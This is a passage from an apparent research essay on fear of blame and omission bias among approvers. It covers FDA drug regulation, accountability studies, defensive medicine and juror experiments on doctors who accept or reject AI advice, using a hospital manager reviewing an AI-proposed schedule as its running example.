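Timeouts rose again, and the threat of punishment didn't make takers fairer. The share who chose an even split fell from 32% to 17%. Third parties deducted money even from takers who split the dollar equally, perhaps because those takers still took half of someone else's dollar. After the average deductions, a taker kept about 69 cents by letting time run out, 66 cents by taking 90 cents, and 40 cents by splitting the dollar equally.

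But participants did not predict this advantage. When asked afterwards, they expected third parties to deduct an average of 22 cents for a timeout and about 24 for grabbing 90 cents. By those estimates, grabbing would have left takers with nearly 3 cents more than timing out. These averages include people who were not takers, so the takers may have expected more leniency. They may also have wanted to avoid disapproval, even if that meant keeping less money, or some may have failed to decide in time.

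Jonathan Baron suggests in *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011), a blog post about the experiments, that a timeout might reflect indecision. A timeout can result from confusion, inattention or difficulty choosing, so a third party has a good reason to punish it less than a deliberate grab. Baron argues that the takers may have been hiding their intentions, and that the game therefore doesn't show how people judge acts and omissions with equal intentions. He also points out that people show omission bias in vaccination decisions, even though they are more likely to be punished for not vaccinating.

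The follow-ups to the game are consistent with Baron's explanation. When takers could get the same 85 cents only by explicitly choosing it, third parties deducted about 30 cents in one follow-up and 27 in the other, compared with 14 and 16 for the timeouts. *The omission effect in moral cognition* (2011), the study of people who pressed a useless button instead of helping, also suggests that leniency towards an omission depends on the omission leaving little evidence of a choice.

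*Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* compared acting and not acting in a more controlled way. Subjects in both conditions had the same options, default and time to decide, and could make an active choice with one click. The study found no evidence that people were more selfish when they could reach the selfish outcome passively. The comparison didn't include the threat of punishment, so the result doesn't contradict the rise in timeouts, but it suggests that inaction may have little appeal once people can't use it to hide a choice.

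The hospital's nearest equivalent of a timeout is an approval request that expires if nobody answers it. A manager who lets it expire can say she was busy or needed more information, even if she decided that approving it was too dangerous for her career. The hospital could remove this excuse by passing unanswered requests to another manager and recording why the first one didn't respond. Automatically approving unanswered requests would also discourage delay, but it would let bad plans through whenever the manager really was busy.

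Passing the decision to someone else is another way to avoid responsibility. In eight experiments with consumers, Steffel and Williams found that people delegated difficult choices they might regret, even when the other person had no particular expertise. They did so mainly to avoid responsibility for a wrong choice, not just to avoid a bad result. In the spare-part study, participants still blamed the manager when the technician decided, which suggests that delegation may protect a manager less than she hopes.

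### Accountability for results and for reasoning

Approvers usually have to explain their decisions long before anyone considers punishing them. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability, which they defined as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings or actions to others. They found that it doesn't reliably improve decisions. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision.

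People often adopt their audience's view when they know what it is. Once they have committed to a decision, they tend to look for arguments that defend it. If a hospital waits until a patient has died to ask the manager for her reasons, she will probably defend her decision. Asking her earlier would give her a chance to notice a mistake.

Tetlock and Richard Boettger reported in 1994 that accountability also strengthened people's preference for the status quo when a change would create victims. Their subjects judged whether a drug that would help some patients and harm others should be available. The hospital manager faces a similar choice, so just knowing that she will have to explain her decision may make her more reluctant to approve the AI schedule.

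The effect of accountability may depend on what people have to explain. They can be held accountable for their results (outcome accountability) or for how they reached the decision (process accountability). The early experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed generally favoured process accountability. In one of these, published in 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action. People who must defend their reasoning can admit that the evidence has changed, but having to defend results gives them a reason to keep hoping that an earlier decision will work out.

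In a 2014 review, Shefali Patil, Ferdinand Vieider and Tetlock warned that process accountability also has weaknesses, because people can follow the approved procedure mechanically and use it to excuse poor results. An approver could fill in every field on a form, attach the forecast and still refuse the plan for a reason nobody examines.

In 2017, Welton Chang and colleagues reported a ten-month forecasting tournament in which they randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability), their methods (process accountability), both or neither. Outcome accountability produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability led to more effective knowledge sharing. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their methods, and they shared knowledge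 better than those who answered only for their accuracy.

The tournament's organisers could score every forecast because each question eventually had an answer. A hospital can't score most of the plans its manager refuses. If its board judged her by results, it would mostly be judging her approvals, and she could avoid bad results by refusing plans. The tournament therefore supports outcome accountability for approvers only where somebody can learn what the refused plans would have done.

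A hospital that wants fewer wrongful refusals could begin by reviewing the reasoning behind refusals as often as it reviews approvals. Each month, a reviewer could examine a random sample of both without knowing the outcomes, which would prevent outcome bias. The manager would need to know about these reviews before she reads the first plan, but she shouldn't know which answers the reviewer prefers. If she learns that the board just wants more approvals, she may approve bad plans along with good ones.

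None of these experiments tested this arrangement on managers who approve AI plans, and a reviewer might still find caution easier to accept than risk. The hospital could check for this by trying a few of the refused schedules in one operating theatre, where close monitoring would limit the harm. The results would show whether the manager is refusing plans that deserved approval and whether the reviewer is missing those mistakes.

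## Observations of regulators, officials and other gatekeepers

Researchers have searched the records of people who decide on others' proposals for a living, looking for signs that fear of blame affects what they approve. Much of this research concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. As with the hospital manager, people are more likely to notice the FDA's mistake when it approves a harmful drug than when it refuses or delays a good one.

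### The argument that the FDA is too cautious

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries too much about errors of commission (approving a drug that kills people) and too little about errors of omission (withholding a drug that would have saved them), and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. They start with a patient whose chance of surviving without the drug is s. The drug raises that chance by i, and its side effects lower it by r:

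value = s + i − w × r

The weight w measures how much worse it is to die from the drug than from the disease. Someone who only wants to stay alive sets w at 1 and takes any drug that is more likely to save her than to kill her. Someone who sets w at 1.5 takes a drug with a 10% risk of killing her only if it has at least a 15% chance of saving her. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer a weight of 1.

They suspect that the FDA doesn't apply a constant weight. In their simplified picture, a drug has to pass separate tests for safety and effectiveness, so a large benefit can't make up for a large risk. They give the example of Zeckhauser's wife Sally, who had advanced breast cancer. One possible treatment was a bone marrow transplant, which killed 4% of patients. Her doctors disliked such procedures, but when the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by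 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered. A regulator that refused every treatment with a death rate above, say, 3% would have ruled it out without considering the benefit.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also think regulators should welcome some uncertainty. Suppose a patient needs treatment twice. An old drug works half the time. A new drug's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely, so it also has a one-half chance of working the first time. If it works, the chance of it working again rises to two thirds. If it fails, the patient can go back to the old drug. Starting with the new drug gives an average of about 1.08 successes, compared with 1 from using the old drug both times.

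This seems to contradict Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting, but both arguments depend on the value of information. Going ahead makes sense when people can learn only by using the drug and can stop if it fails. Viscusi and Zeckhauser agree that waiting is worthwhile if it would settle the question within a month, but rare side effects often show up only after a drug is on sale.

Their evidence about the FDA's behaviour is weaker than their argument, and they admit that the agency's tendency to assume the worst about uncertain drugs is "not well documented". In the early 1980s, they ran a training programme for FDA officials and asked why the officials didn't want to rely on estimated risks when a drug's side effects were uncertain. Most answered that they didn't want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The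 FDA itself had never approved thalidomide for morning sickness.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also describe a survey of 91 state judges, who imagined running a drug company that could sell either an old drug that killed 1 patient in 100,000 or a new one with an estimated risk of 1 in 150,000. Some scientists thought the new drug's risk was zero, and others thought it could be as high as 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug's estimated risk was lower, 57% of the judges chose the old one, mostly because they expected the company to face more liability if a patient died from a drug whose risk was uncertain. This is good evidence that professionals expect blame for uncertain choices, but the judges were not regulators and were protecting an imaginary company.

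A third kind of evidence is the "drug lag", the delay between a drug's approval in other countries and its approval in the United States. The FDA approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had done so. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the lag has shrunk. The share of new American drugs approved first in the United States rose from 28% before 1992 to 50% after a 1997 reform.

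Several other critics are advocates of looser regulation. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, a web page that argues against the agency's powers, illustrates the imbalance with a boy called Tommy. If a new drug kills him, television reporters interview his parents, but if he dies because the FDA hasn't yet allowed a drug he needed, his parents may never learn that the drug exists.

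The page also quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to approve a new type of insulin after four months. His supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because of how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application, so the supervisor's fear seems to have delayed approval by only weeks.

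*Drug Evaluations* also complains that the FDA largely ignores the harm done by wrongful refusals. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a polemic against delay, cites a 1973 analysis by the economist Sam Peltzman, which found that a 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work had sharply slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety. However, a fall in the number of new drugs doesn't show how many of the missing ones would have helped anyone.

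*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) found only 15 studies of such factors, 10 of which mainly measured how quickly the FDA decided. Some of the others compared the FDA's decisions with the votes of its advisory committees, whose outside experts see much of the same evidence but face less blame if a drug turns out badly. One study of meetings from 2010 to 2015 found that in 81% of disagreements, the FDA declined to approve a product that the committee supported. But a study with data through 2021 found that the FDA approved drugs more often than its committees recommended, particularly after negative votes.

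The first result fits the idea that fear of blame makes approvers cautious, but many of the disagreements were about the clinical evidence, and the FDA may know things that a committee doesn't. The second result is hard to explain by fear of wrongful approval. Forrest and colleagues also reviewed interviews in which drug regulators described the FDA as more willing to take risks than its European counterpart.

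### A different standard for each disease

Before approving a drug, the FDA usually wants trials in which it beats a placebo or an existing treatment by more than luck would easily explain. By convention, a useless drug would pass this test only 2.5% of the time. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what this figure should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They recommend 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual standard much too strict, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it too lax.

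Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier version with the same title. They find the trial size and standard that minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs, refusing useful ones and running the trial. To measure how bad a disease is, they add its deaths to the years people live with disability because of it (weighted by how severe the disability is), and divide by the number of people who have the disease or die from it. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07. The table shows some of their results.

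| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing a drug that works is about ten times as bad as suffering the side effects of one that doesn't. For a patient with prostate cancer, missing the drug is slightly less bad than suffering the side effects. The usual standard was stricter than the calculated one for 20 of the 25 diseases and laxer for the other five. This supports the claim that the FDA's standard is often too strict, but using one standard for all diseases needn't come from fear of blame. Montazerhodjat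 and Lo say that manufacturers used the standard's error rates before medical researchers adopted them.

The calculation makes the strong assumptions that half of the drugs in trials work and that every useless drug has harmful side effects. It also counts the full severity of the disease as the harm of refusing a drug that works, although many useful drugs relieve only part of a disease. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the harm of refusing it would fall from 0.71 to about 0.07. The best standard would then probably be much closer to 4.5%, the figure Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate for a similarly rare type of pneumonia with a severity of 0.07.

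*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) suggests that the best standard may also depend on how much money a drug would make. It puts the cost of a large trial at $200 million. At that cost, a company that knows its drug is useless but has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck would break even on average if approval were worth $8 billion. The FDA may therefore need a stricter standard for the most profitable drugs and could relax it for less profitable ones. An AI system can draft another plan at almost no cost, so a developer who earns money from approvals has even less reason to hold back weak plans.

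The FDA treats urgent drugs differently in other ways. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the products it approved between 1980 and 2022 had a special designation or went through a faster process. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions of the faster programmes that the statistical standard changes with disease severity.

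### When people notice delay

AIDS patients in the 1980s could often see how delay might harm them, because they knew which drugs were in trials and that they might die before the FDA approved those drugs. On 11 October 1988, activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that two weeks later, the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. In terms of the approval threshold, the protesters had raised the blame for lost benefits.

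AIDS may not have been a complete exception. Forrest and colleagues describe a 2002 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease they treated received more media coverage and had wealthier patient groups. Patients with an obscure disease and no patient organisation may therefore wait longer. In the hospital, patients on the waiting list are unlikely to protest against the refusal of a schedule they have never heard of.

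Public pressure can also lead the FDA to approve drugs on weak evidence. In 2016, it approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, after patients campaigned strongly for it, although a committee had voted against it. In 2021, it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its advisers, who doubted that the drug worked and worried about its safety. A congressional inquiry later criticised the agency for working too closely with the manufacturer.

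In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for deadlines, which made delay more visible for every drug. The agency now aims to decide within six months on priority drugs, which offer major advances, and within ten months on most others. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, between 1993 and 2003 median approval times fell from 22 months to about 12 for standard drugs and from 14 months to about 6 for priority drugs.

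Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, argue that deadlines create their own imbalance in blame because a missed FDA deadline is immediately visible, while the results of a poor decision emerge slowly, if at all. In an earlier study, described in *Harvard Magazine*'s "Prescription for Error?", Carpenter and two colleagues found that a new drug was 2.7 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as in the two months after. These last-minute approvals also led to more safety problems.

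The FDA found mistakes in that study's data, and Carpenter published corrected figures in 2008. *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, from KFF Health News, reports that 15% of the 88 drugs the FDA approved near a deadline later received its most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. These are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few mistakes could change the result. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings in the original data but said the FDA's own records had missed many too.

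In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues used more years of data and again found more safety problems after last-minute approvals. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study also contained errors and ignored other likely causes. After correcting for both, they found no statistically significant link between last-minute approvals and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the outcome, but the criticisms still leave the link in doubt.

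Even if the link is real, it may not mean that deadlines made the FDA more lenient. The agency can meet a deadline by refusing a drug as well as by approving it, so a deadline mainly removes the option of waiting. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that officials who are short of time neglect the final discussions about warnings and managing a drug's risks. Similarly, if a hospital makes its manager answer every proposal within a week, good plans could go ahead without the precautions they need.

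Counting only safety problems also makes quick approval look worse than it is. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that priority drugs were twice as likely as others to need label changes after approval. But their median benefit was 0.175 years of healthy life per patient, or about two months, compared with less than three days for standard drugs. The faster review didn't cause the larger benefit, since the FDA gives priority to drugs it expects to be major advances. But patients received that benefit sooner.

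### Consent and objection

An AI system can carry out a plan unless its user objects, or wait until the user approves. American drug law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept replying that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company was still waiting when doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused birth defects.

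If Kelsey had done nothing, Americans could have bought thalidomide within two months. Her refusals were therefore acts, like Henry's veto of the share switch in Ritov and Baron's study, and the company complained about them repeatedly. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Correct refusals rarely earn credit, but hers could because the drug did harm people in countries that had allowed it.

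Congress changed the default that same year, and a company now has to wait until the FDA approves its drug. Harvard News Office (2008) reports that the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months in the 1950s, and reviews became slower as it added procedures after thalidomide and other failures. The change in default probably contributed to the slowdown, but the 1962 law also required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which takes time under any default.

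The FDA still uses an objection rule for trials. A company can start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser reported in 2016 that the agency had put about 9% of the trials proposed in one year on hold. Leonard Sacks and colleagues found in 2014 that the FDA had turned down half of 302 applications to sell new types of drug at the first attempt. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of the default, because a trial exposes a small number of people under close supervision, while an approved drug may reach millions.

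The two rules suit the two decisions quite well. A trial produces the information needed for the later decision and is easy to stop, so a reviewer who lets one go ahead by mistake can usually limit the harm. A hospital could do the same by letting a pilot in one theatre start after a month unless the manager objects, but requiring her consent before the new schedule replaces the old one everywhere.

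A rule that lets a plan go ahead unless someone objects is riskier when nobody monitors the results. Before 1962, American companies could hand out experimental drugs without the FDA's permission, and Richardson-Merrell gave thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors while Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was still refusing to approve it for sale. Some American children were born with defects as a result. Companies can still sell most dietary supplements without approval, and the FDA has to show that a product is unsafe before it can ban it. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss products, in 1997 but didn't ban it until 2004.

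The default for new chemicals in the United States changed in 2016. Before then, a company could begin making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency unless the agency intervened. Congress then required the agency to reach a finding on every new chemical before production could start, and a backlog soon built up. As with drugs in 1962, the same law changed what the agency had to consider, so it isn't possible to say how much of the delay came from the default alone.

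### Managers who protect themselves

For a 2019 paper, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about "defensive decisions", in which managers believe one option is best for the organisation but choose another to protect themselves if something goes wrong. They asked the managers about their motives directly, whereas the FDA studies infer officials' motives from their decisions. About 80% of the managers said at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. On average, they described a quarter of those ten decisions as defensive.

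This is some of the most direct evidence that fear of blame changes real decisions. The managers compared the options by their own judgment at the time, so the researchers didn't need to know how the rejected options would have turned out. But managers can misjudge which option is best, and they may misremember or hide their motives. The figures also don't show how much the organisation lost, because a defensive choice could be almost as good as the best one.

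A defensive choice can also be an approval. A manager might approve an expensive consultant's report because nobody will criticise her for asking an expert, or approve an AI system's plan so that she can blame the system later. The survey supports the premise that approvers sometimes put their own safety first, but whether approval or refusal is safer for them depends on where they work.

### Doctors who fear lawsuits

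In medicine, fear of blame often leads people to do more. A doctor who decides against a scan and misses a tumour may face a lawsuit, while one who orders an unnecessary scan usually faces only a complaint about the cost. Researchers use the term "defensive medicine" for ordering tests and treatments mainly to protect against lawsuits.

Defensive medicine is hard to measure, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order the same scan as one who is only being careful. In a 2019 paper, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied it in the US military's health system. During the period they studied, active-duty soldiers couldn't sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their families could. Both groups could sue over treatment in civilian hospitals. When the military closed a hospital on a base, many patients had to move to civilian hospitals, which gave soldiers a right to sue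 that their families already had. Frakes and Gruber could therefore use the families to estimate how much soldiers' care would have changed without the new right to sue.

In "Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity", Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They called this evidence suggestive, and their measurements could have missed a small harm. The effect might be larger in ordinary hospitals, because military families who sue have to sue the government rather than the doctor, and the government pays any damages.

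A general preference for inaction does not easily explain this result, because the doctors were doing something extra and did more of it when somebody could blame them. If an AI system proposed additional tests for thousands of patients, a doctor who feared lawsuits might approve the plan even if she doubted that the tests would help. She might also resist a plan to stop unnecessary tests, since a lawyer could use the case against her if one patient later turned out to need a test.

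### Goalkeepers who jump

Professional goalkeepers have strong reasons to act even when staying still might be better. For a 2007 paper, Michael Bar-Eli, Ilana Ritov and three colleagues studied 286 penalty kicks from top football leagues and championships. A goalkeeper has to commit before he can see clearly where the ball is going. The goalkeepers jumped to one side 94% of the time, although 29% of the kicks went to the centre. Those who stayed in the centre saved a third of the kicks, compared with about 13% for those who jumped.

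Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory. Goalkeepers normally jump, so they expect to feel worse about letting in a goal if they stood still than if they jumped. A survey of 32 top goalkeepers supported the idea that jumping is normal. In this case, anticipated regret would produce an action bias.

The evidence that goalkeepers are wrong to jump so often is not conclusive. They stayed in the centre for only about 18 of the kicks and saved 6 of them, so by a standard calculation the true save rate could be anywhere from 13% to 59%. At the bottom of that range, staying would be no better than jumping. Any advantage would also shrink if goalkeepers stayed more often, because fewer kickers would aim at the centre.

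Unlike a drug regulator, a goalkeeper sees the result whatever he does, and so do thousands of spectators. If he does jump too often, good information about outcomes evidently isn't enough to stop him. Sending a hospital manager reports on the plans she refused might likewise have little effect if everyone around her still regards refusal as normal.

### Why caution and bias look alike

Neither a high refusal rate nor a clean safety record shows whether a regulator is biased towards refusal. For example, two regulators might each receive 100 drugs. The first receives 40 good drugs and 60 harmful ones, and approves only the good ones. The second receives 60 good drugs and 40 harmful ones, but is so afraid of mistakes that it approves only the 40 good drugs with the strongest evidence. Both approve 40 drugs, refuse 60 and never have to withdraw one, so their records don't show that the second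 refused 20 drugs that would have helped people.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that a regulator that hardly ever has to withdraw a drug is almost certainly too strict. Of the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, only 16 had to leave the market. But a regulator that made no mistakes would never have to withdraw a drug either, so a low withdrawal rate is evidence of excessive caution only if it is also clear that many of the refused drugs were good.

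In the study by Sacks and colleagues, the FDA turned down 151 applications at first and later approved 71 of them. Some of those 71 refusals may have been wrongful, but later approval does not prove it. Companies often return with new trials, a different dose or a clearer label, so the FDA may have been right both to refuse the first version and to approve the second.

Researchers could also look at countries that approved a drug earlier, but this comparison has a problem too. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a finding that drugs first sold abroad caused more adverse reactions in the United States than drugs first sold in the United States. Companies may take their riskier drugs to other countries first, or the FDA may spend longer on drugs that look dangerous. Either way, the drugs the FDA delays differ from the ones it approves quickly, so researchers can't use the safety of the quickly approved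 drugs to infer what would have happened if the FDA had approved the others sooner.

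## Experiments on who is blamed for accepting or rejecting AI advice

A regulator's records rarely show what a refused drug would have done. Researchers who study blame can avoid this problem by inventing cases in which someone accepts or rejects an AI system's advice and a patient or client is harmed. The researchers decide what participants learn about the other option.

### The chemotherapy dose

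Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician treating a woman for ovarian cancer. The hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend doses of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. Each participant read one of the four versions, and the patient was harmed in all of them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

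Legal scholars had warned that following unusual AI advice would increase a physician's liability, because the law favours standard care. Dai and Singh assume the same about the prevailing rules in their model. If jurors agreed, a physician could protect herself by rejecting the unusual dose and giving the usual one.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants in 2023 and extended it to Germany. German courts have no lay juries for these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed physicians at four university hospitals as well as ordinary German adults. The table gives the average ratings. Its last two rows, calculated from the others, show how much following the AI system and giving the standard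 dose each raised the ratings.

| | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends standard dose, physician accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| AI recommends standard dose, physician rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| AI recommends nonstandard dose, physician accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| AI recommends nonstandard dose, physician rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
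| **Gain from following the AI system** | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Gain from giving the standard dose** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a 7-point scale.)

In every group, a physician who rejected standard advice and gave the unusual dose got the lowest rating. Rejecting nonstandard advice gave no clear protection. The 2020 sample of US adults rated the physician who rejected it slightly lower than the one who accepted it, and the other three groups showed no significant difference. But the tests could rule out only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and a smaller difference might still matter to a physician facing a lawsuit.

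Both teams conclude that people consider both whether the treatment was standard and whether the physician followed the AI system. This describes the lay groups well. The evidence that German physicians cared whether the dose was standard is weaker, since the effect on their ratings was not statistically significant. With only 248 physicians in the analysis, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

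Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to follow AI advice would grow as AI became more common. But among US adults, the gain from following it fell by about two thirds in three years. The second study worded its question differently, so the drop may not reflect a change in attitudes, but it does not support the prediction.

About a third of the participants who finished failed the comprehension checks, and Tobia and colleagues excluded them. The exclusions seem to have removed more people who had read about a rejection, leaving 595 of them and 761 who had read about an acceptance. The results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

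The hospital manager's old schedule is like the standard dose, and the AI system's proposal is like the nonstandard one. On this evidence, if a patient were harmed, people would judge the manager about as harshly for keeping the old schedule as for adopting the new one. That contradicts the first premise of the hypothesis, that people judge harm from an approved plan more harshly than equal harm from a refusal.

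But the physician gives the patient a drug in all four versions, so none of them tests how people judge doing nothing. The rejected advice also always turned out to be right, which the manager's critics could seldom establish about a schedule that never ran. The experiment starts from a harm that everybody can see, but as Tobia and colleagues point out, a physician's overall risk depends on how likely harm is as well as on how jurors would judge it. A manager who refuses a good plan may face no inquiry.

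### The missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied how jurors judge a radiologist who misses something on a scan. In their first study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits, one over bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other over an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five conditions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used an AI system, what the system had found and whether the jurors learned its error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed.

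| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI system | Just over 56% |
| The AI system also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI system also found no bleed, and jurors learned how often it misses one | About 33% |
| The AI system found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI system that agreed with the radiologist helped her a little, and one that disagreed hurt her much more. Bernstein calls the second effect an "AI penalty". He suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that learning its error rates makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it.

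Some of the penalty may reflect a sensible inference. If the AI system found the bleed, the scan must have contained signs of it, and perhaps a careful radiologist would have noticed them. The bleed was probably hard to see if the AI system also missed it. Jurors who reason this way use the AI system's answer as evidence about the radiologist's care, and may not object to her disagreeing with a machine. They could still give this evidence too much weight. An AI system that flags many healthy scans will also flag most real bleeds, and a radiologist who followed all its warnings would alarm many patients needlessly.

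An inquiry into the refused hospital schedule could make the same mistake if it looked only at the one forecast that came true. The hospital could guard against this by recording all the system's forecasts, including the wrong ones, and showing them to anyone who reviews the manager's decisions.

The second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, also used the brain bleed case. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read that an AI system had flagged the scan as abnormal but the radiologist had reported no bleeding. She read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

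The 53% is close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the first study, so reading the scan independently may remove most of the AI penalty. The comparison is rough because the samples differ. AJMC (2026), a news site on managed care, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI system also misses the abnormality.

The study didn't examine why two readings looked better. One plausible reason is that they seemed more careful. Reb and Connolly found that people expect less regret after a careful decision. But reading a scan twice doesn't guarantee a better answer. A radiologist who has already decided that a scan is clear may look for reasons to defend that conclusion, as people in the accountability research often did once they had committed themselves.

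The hospital manager could likewise write down what she thinks the theatres need before she opens the AI system's plan. If she then refuses the plan, she can use the note to show that she had her own reasons. But if she approves it, the note may show that she had doubts, so writing it could make refusal safer for her and approval riskier.

### Blame for an omission

The radiologist's mistake was an omission, because she missed a bleed and did not raise the alarm. Jurors blamed her more when she had disregarded the AI system's advice to act, although a general leniency towards omissions might have led them to excuse her. Her job probably matters, since hospitals employ radiologists to find abnormalities, and Haidt and Baron found less leniency towards omissions by people in responsible roles.

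The radiologist's case isn't purely an omission, because a missed bleed may lead someone else to give the patient a clot-dissolving drug, which doctors use for many strokes and which can make bleeding worse. The more important difference from the hospital manager's case is that the AI system flagged one identifiable patient, who was then harmed, while nobody can say which of the four hundred people the new schedule would help.

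An AI system could close that gap. Suppose it told the manager that a particular man on the waiting list was getting worse and should have his operation this week. If she refused and he died, her colleagues would see a named patient, a warning and a refusal, much as the jurors did. She might therefore approve plans to help named patients more readily than plans with larger benefits spread over people nobody can identify.

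The same pressure can lead people to approve bad AI advice. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that the serious consequences of wrongly disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing. The result is defensive medicine, in which patients go through unnecessary scans and worry, and everyone pays for the extra care.

Interviews suggest that some doctors foresee this blame. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric medicine, were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from an AI recommendation. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, some radiologists in Britain's National Health Service were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with software that sorted chest X-rays, but they soon became comfortable overruling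 it. They pointed out that they knew the patient's history, which the software didn't have.

Real lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence than hypothetical ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an opinion article from September 2026 reporting that the body handling negligence claims against the NHS in England had received its first claims naming AI use as a possible factor.

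### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Jurors judge someone else's decision, but participants in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) also judged themselves. In the first of four studies, 302 people imagined processing bank loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. The team's work turned out to be discriminatory, and the story left unclear whether the participant or their partner had caused this. Participants paired with the AI system rated their own responsibility at about 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those paired with a human colleague.

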